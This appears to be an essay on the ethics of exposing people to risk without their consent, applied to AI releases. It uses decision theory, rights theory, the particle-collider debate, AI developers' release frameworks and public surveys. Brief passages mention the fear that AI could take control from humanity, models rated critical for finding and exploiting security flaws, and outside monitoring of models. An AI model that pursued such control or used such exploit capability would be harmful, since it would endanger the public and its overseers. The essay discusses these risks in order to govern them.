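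There are good reasons to fear a common disaster more, but many of them concern how bad the outcome is rather than our attitude to risk. When harm strikes everyone at once, there may be nobody left to treat the injured or rebuild. Suppose this raises each person's loss from 600 units to 1,200. The release is then worth about −0.20 units even to a risk-neutral person, so a planner can refuse it without being risk-averse.

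### Few people or many, once or often

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Others* (Zhou 2026), a student thesis at Princeton University, offers regulators a rule drawn from medical uses of AI. Zhou argues that decision-makers must defer to patients' attitudes to risk when those attitudes are known. When they are unknown, the right approach depends on how many people a decision affects and how often someone has to make it. For rare decisions, a decision-maker may use any rational attitude to risk if few people are affected, but must avoid risk if many are. For frequent decisions, she must maximise expected utility.

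This position combines all three views, and Zhou concludes that regulators need not treat new technologies as a special category where attitudes to risk are concerned. But it isn't obvious how the rule applies to a release. An AI therapist may make thousands of choices a day, while the regulator approves it only once. The rule requires risk neutrality if we count the therapist's choices, but requires the regulator to avoid risk if we count hers.

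Counting choices also seems inadequate, because frequent choices favour risk neutrality only if their results are largely independent. If they are, having many people also makes the total more predictable, so the number of people isn't by itself a reason for more caution about the total. A regulator would do better to find out whether one failure could harm many of the patients at once.

### How cost-benefit analysis treats caution

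Governments often assess policies using cost-benefit analysis, which adds up what people stand to gain and lose. Thoma explains in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* that analysts can handle risk in two quite different ways.

One approach is to measure people's preferences over the gambles a policy would expose them to, for instance by asking how much they would pay to have the policy or to avoid it. This broadly follows the deferential view. If everyone in the release example has r(p) = p², each would need at least 0.20 units in compensation to accept the release, so the release has a total value of about −201,000 and fails the test.

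The other method measures how much people value the possible outcomes and then takes the average. Health economists do this with quality-adjusted life-years. Other analysts use subjective well-being, which they measure by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives or how they feel from moment to moment. The release has a total value of 399,000 under this method, so it passes. Thoma observes that this method imposes risk neutrality on everyone, whatever their actual attitudes. An analyst who follows the usual practice in health economics has therefore already sided against deferring to those attitudes.

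Analysts usually assume that people maximise expected utility, which can lead them to mismeasure preferences about risk. Suppose a person would pay 19 units to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 600. An analyst might infer that the person would pay a hundredth as much, or 0.19 units, to avoid a chance a hundred times smaller. That is roughly right if the person's risk function is a power function. But someone with the risk function r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p) would pay about 1.9 units, ten times the estimate. The estimate is too low by a larger factor as the chance gets smaller, so the error matters most for unlikely disasters.

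Neither method distinguishes independent harms from a common event, since both start with individuals and add up the results. An analyst who thinks a common disaster is worse has to say so separately. She should also report who gains and who loses, because a positive total can hide expected losses to many people. If only 700,000 of the million people gain from the release and all of them bear the risk, the average total is still about 99,000. If the chance of harm were 1 in 500, each person would lose about 0.2 units on average, but the total could still be positive if a company earned 0.3 units per person.

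### Rights against risk

The 300,000 people who gain nothing face a small chance of losing 600 units, and no rational attitude to risk would lead them to choose that. Their attitudes affect only how much compensation they would need. A risk-neutral person would need 0.6 units, someone with r(p) = p² about 1.2, and someone with r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p) about 19. If the company offers them nothing, they may object that it has no right to expose them at all.

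Many philosophers think we have a right that others not put us at risk of harm, but it is hard to say what this right forbids. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, starts with someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man and happens not to hurt him. This seems to violate the man's rights. Making toast also creates a tiny risk of a fire that kills a neighbour, but it doesn't violate the neighbour's rights.

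Smith raises two objections to the obvious solution, a threshold that limits the right to fairly high risks. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 500,000. If the player picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet, the sleeping man's risk falls to 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold. The game still seems to violate his rights, and stopping the player by force would still be legitimate.

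The other objection, from the philosopher David McCarthy, concerns risks spread over many people. Suppose a man can secretly dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, or in a river, where a million people each have a 1 in a million chance. If the threshold lies between these figures, only dumping in the pond violates anyone's rights. But dumping in the river is much more likely to harm somebody, with a probability of about 63% if the risks are independent. A company that relied on a threshold for each person's risk could make its product look more acceptable by exposing more people to less risk each.

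McCarthy concludes that every risk infringes a right, however slightly, but that people may infringe a right if they have a strong enough reason. The strength of the right depends on the severity of the harm multiplied by its probability. Smith objects that rights are very weak if a wish for toast can outweigh them. McCarthy also suggests that playing Russian roulette is worse than making toast because the player intends to impose the risk. Smith answers with the example of a man whose toaster is broken and who plays Russian roulette because someone has promised him toast for it. This man doesn't want to endanger anybody, but his action is hardly any better than that of a player who does. A company therefore can't excuse a dangerous release by saying that it only wanted the revenue.

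Smith's own solution is to distinguish risk as probability from risk based on what is normal. This could explain the difference between the two activities, since a fatal toaster fire would be abnormal, while picking the loaded revolver is as normal a result of the game as picking any other revolver.

None of this takes account of people's own attitudes to risk. Stockholm University's *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights* describes Hecht's project, which tries to do so. Hecht agrees with McCarthy that rights against risk vary in strength, but objects that an average ignores aversion to risk. Hecht argues that if rights protect our interests, their strength should depend on how much each of us values what they protect, and that our attitudes to risk are evidence of how much we value it. In the release example, a cautious person might then have a right about twice as strong as a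 risk-neutral person's.

Hecht's account would give decision-makers a reason to defer even when they aren't acting for anyone's sake. But it treats caution as a sign of how much someone values her health, whereas on Buchak's theory two people can value their health equally and differ only in caution. The account also implies that people who take risks have weaker rights against harm, which Hecht recognises as a possible problem. A company could find it easier to justify imposing a risk on a town of motorcyclists than on a town of careful drivers, although the motorcyclists never agreed to bear that risk.

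Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, gives more weight to the reasons for the risk. People have a right not to be exposed to relevant harm without sufficient reason, but within limits they also have a right to do things that impose risks on others. He separates risks to freedom, where a general ban would restrict people's lives too much, from risks to well-being, where a general permission would leave others too exposed. Driving to work is plausibly in the first group. A release that could severely harm a million people seems to be in the second, so the company would need a reason that the people exposed could recognise as sufficient, and its own profit would probably not be enough.

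Another suggestion is to allow risky acts and compensate the victims, which Robert Nozick considered but did not find fully satisfying. This might work for independent harms, because a company could pay about 1,000 people. But a shared disaster may leave no company to pay and nobody to receive the money. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, makes this point about catastrophes in general. A landowner who must pay for any damage acts at his own peril, but a catastrophe is "at everyone's peril", so the law has to intervene beforehand.

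Thresholds also assume that someone could know each person's numerical chance of harm. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, doubts this. She imagines a conscientious owner who wants to know how likely his Pit Bull is to injure someone on a walk. If dog walking led to 365 serious accidents in 365 million hours, the average chance would be one in a million per hour. But his dog, his route and his habits are all unusual in ways he can't quantify. Burri concludes that moral principles should not refer to exact individual risks, though averages for larger groups can still be useful. Such averages are often enough for a regulator, because she makes one rule for the whole group, but they aren't available for a technology so new that it has no past cases.

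### Asking for permission

Consent would answer many of these objections. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it starts to lift. He asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing them all. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström contrasts the driver, who asked, with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to decide whether to release the AI model GPT-5. Häggström thinks such a release might eventually lead to a system that takes control from humanity, and notes that hardly any of the eight billion people at risk had a say.

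Häggström does not think informed consent, as used in medicine, can simply be extended to everyone exposed to the risks of AI. Giving everyone a veto would stop almost any large project, and without a veto it is misleading to call the procedure informed consent. He proposes collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. This would be much better than nothing, but most of the people exposed to a global technology live outside the country whose voters would decide, and a majority could still accept a risk that a cautious minority had good reason to refuse.

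Consent is easiest to obtain when people can avoid the technology. If those who dislike the gamble can decline the product and avoid its risks, the company can let everyone follow their own attitude to risk without averaging their attitudes or holding a vote. Redesigning a product so that people can opt out may therefore respect their attitudes more than any method of combining them.

### Medicines and colliders

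Medicines come closest to this. A regulator decides whether a medicine's benefits justify its risks for the patients it is meant to treat, so a public body sets the limit, not the manufacturer. Volunteers consent to the trials, and most patients can refuse a prescription once a medicine is approved. The regulator can therefore approve a medicine that only some reasonable people would take, as Buchak suggests for trials of HIV cures, and leave the final choice to patients and their doctors.

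Vaccines fit this pattern less well. Parents usually decide for young children, and refusing a vaccine also imposes risk on others because it may expose them to infection. But side effects usually occur independently from person to person, and if doctors give the first doses gradually, a regulator may discover an unexpected harm before it reaches most people.

Public bodies can be much less strict about risks they create themselves than about risks created by private companies. According to Johnson, when the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration regulate companies, they often treat a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person as a reason to act. In 2000, a US Department of Energy laboratory started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider to study collisions between atomic nuclei. Critics feared that it might produce a particle of "strange matter" that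 would eventually destroy the Earth. Under one model, the chance was at most 1 in 10,000, which a report commissioned by the laboratory described as a comfortable margin of error. A later version changed the figure to 1 in 100,000.

These were upper bounds, and Johnson says that every serious commentator considers the probability small. Still, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to an average of more than 700,000 deaths. For someone with 40 years left to live, it means an average loss of about a day and a half of life, or the equivalent of about three days if her risk function is p². The experiment probably would not have benefited the average person that much.

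The department judged the risk of its own experiment without asking the public. Courts could do little, because American law protects federal agencies from most lawsuits, and the main exception allows people to claim damages only after the harm has occurred. Johnson thinks that agency scientists are likely to misjudge such risks, partly because they have an interest in the research, and that ordinary judges should be able to review them. Judges would be independent, but they would still need some view of how much risk is acceptable, and their choice of risk attitude could be as arbitrary as a laboratory's.

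### AI developers and their thresholds

Developers of the most capable AI systems largely decide for themselves when a system is safe enough to release. OpenAI does this under its Preparedness Framework. In the first version, as Häggström describes it, the company tested each model in four dangerous areas, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and rated the risk in each as low, medium, high or critical. The highest of the four ratings determined what OpenAI allowed itself to do with the model.

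Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising this framework after a model called Astra came close to the critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI was also introducing monitoring that adds about 20% to its computing costs. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find and work out how to exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for the release.

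In November, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI had passed 304 critical findings to the kernel's maintainers. Anyone who relies on Linux benefits if the maintainers fix the flaws in time, and is in danger if attackers get a similar tool first. These users can't opt out. A single flaw could affect many of them at once, so the risk resembles the common event more than the independent harms.

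OpenAI defines its levels by what a model can do. They don't set a probability of severe harm above which the company must hold a model back, so we can't compare them with figures such as 1 in 600 or 1 in 1,200. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) similarly criticizes AI safety frameworks in general for failing to settle "How safe is safe enough?" It distinguishes risk tolerance, the amount of risk that a society or an individual will withstand, from a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act. A developer can set a threshold by itself, but it has to consult people outside the company to learn what a society will tolerate.

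Outsiders have recently gained a larger role. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. The evaluations should produce better evidence about how likely harm is, but they don't establish what likelihood is acceptable, and the assessors don't represent the people exposed to the risk.

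The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept for the sake of AI, and says his own is 2%. He argues that humanity faces other dangers anyway and that AI might save us from them. Häggström doesn't state his own figure, but says it is far below the current risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages. He calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, but hesitates to rely on averages when the probabilities are so small and the stakes so large.

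He also warns against applying such a figure to each release. If every new model from every company carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. This would be a serious mistake, because Aaronson accepts 2% in return for everything that advanced AI might bring. One new version of a model brings only a small part of that, so the limit for a single release should depend on what that release adds.

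### What members of the public accept

Surveys can give some idea of what people would say if companies asked them about the risk. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians. *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (University of Queensland, 2026) dates the survey's technical report to November 2025. In the survey, 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the chance of dying is about 1 in 30 million per flight. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending everyone's life by 20 years.

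Caution about one's own life can hardly explain this refusal. Suppose someone has 40 years left and would lose them all in a catastrophe. With r(p) = p², a 99% chance of 20 more years and a 1% chance of losing 40 is worth nearly 19 years to her. Caution alone would make her refuse only if her risk function were about p⁴⁰, far beyond Buchak's limit. Her refusal is easier to understand if she is thinking of her children or humanity's future, doesn't believe in the promised benefits, or thinks that nobody is entitled to make this trade for everyone else. A company that treated her answer only as evidence of her attitude to risk would misunderstand her objection.

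Four-fifths of the Australians also said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if this cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a fifty-year delay. Answers to hypothetical questions may change once people know what they would lose by a delay. Even so, a developer who can reduce a risk has options other than releasing a product as it is or abandoning it.

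In the release example, suppose further testing would halve the chance of harm to 1 in 2,000 but reduce the benefit by a tenth. The release would then be worth 0.60 to a risk-neutral person, 0.30 to someone with r(p) = p² and 0.12 to someone with r(p) = p²·⁵⁸⁵. All three would prefer to wait for the tests and would accept the release afterwards. Someone with r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p) would still value it at about −12.5, so she would keep objecting unless the company could leave her out.
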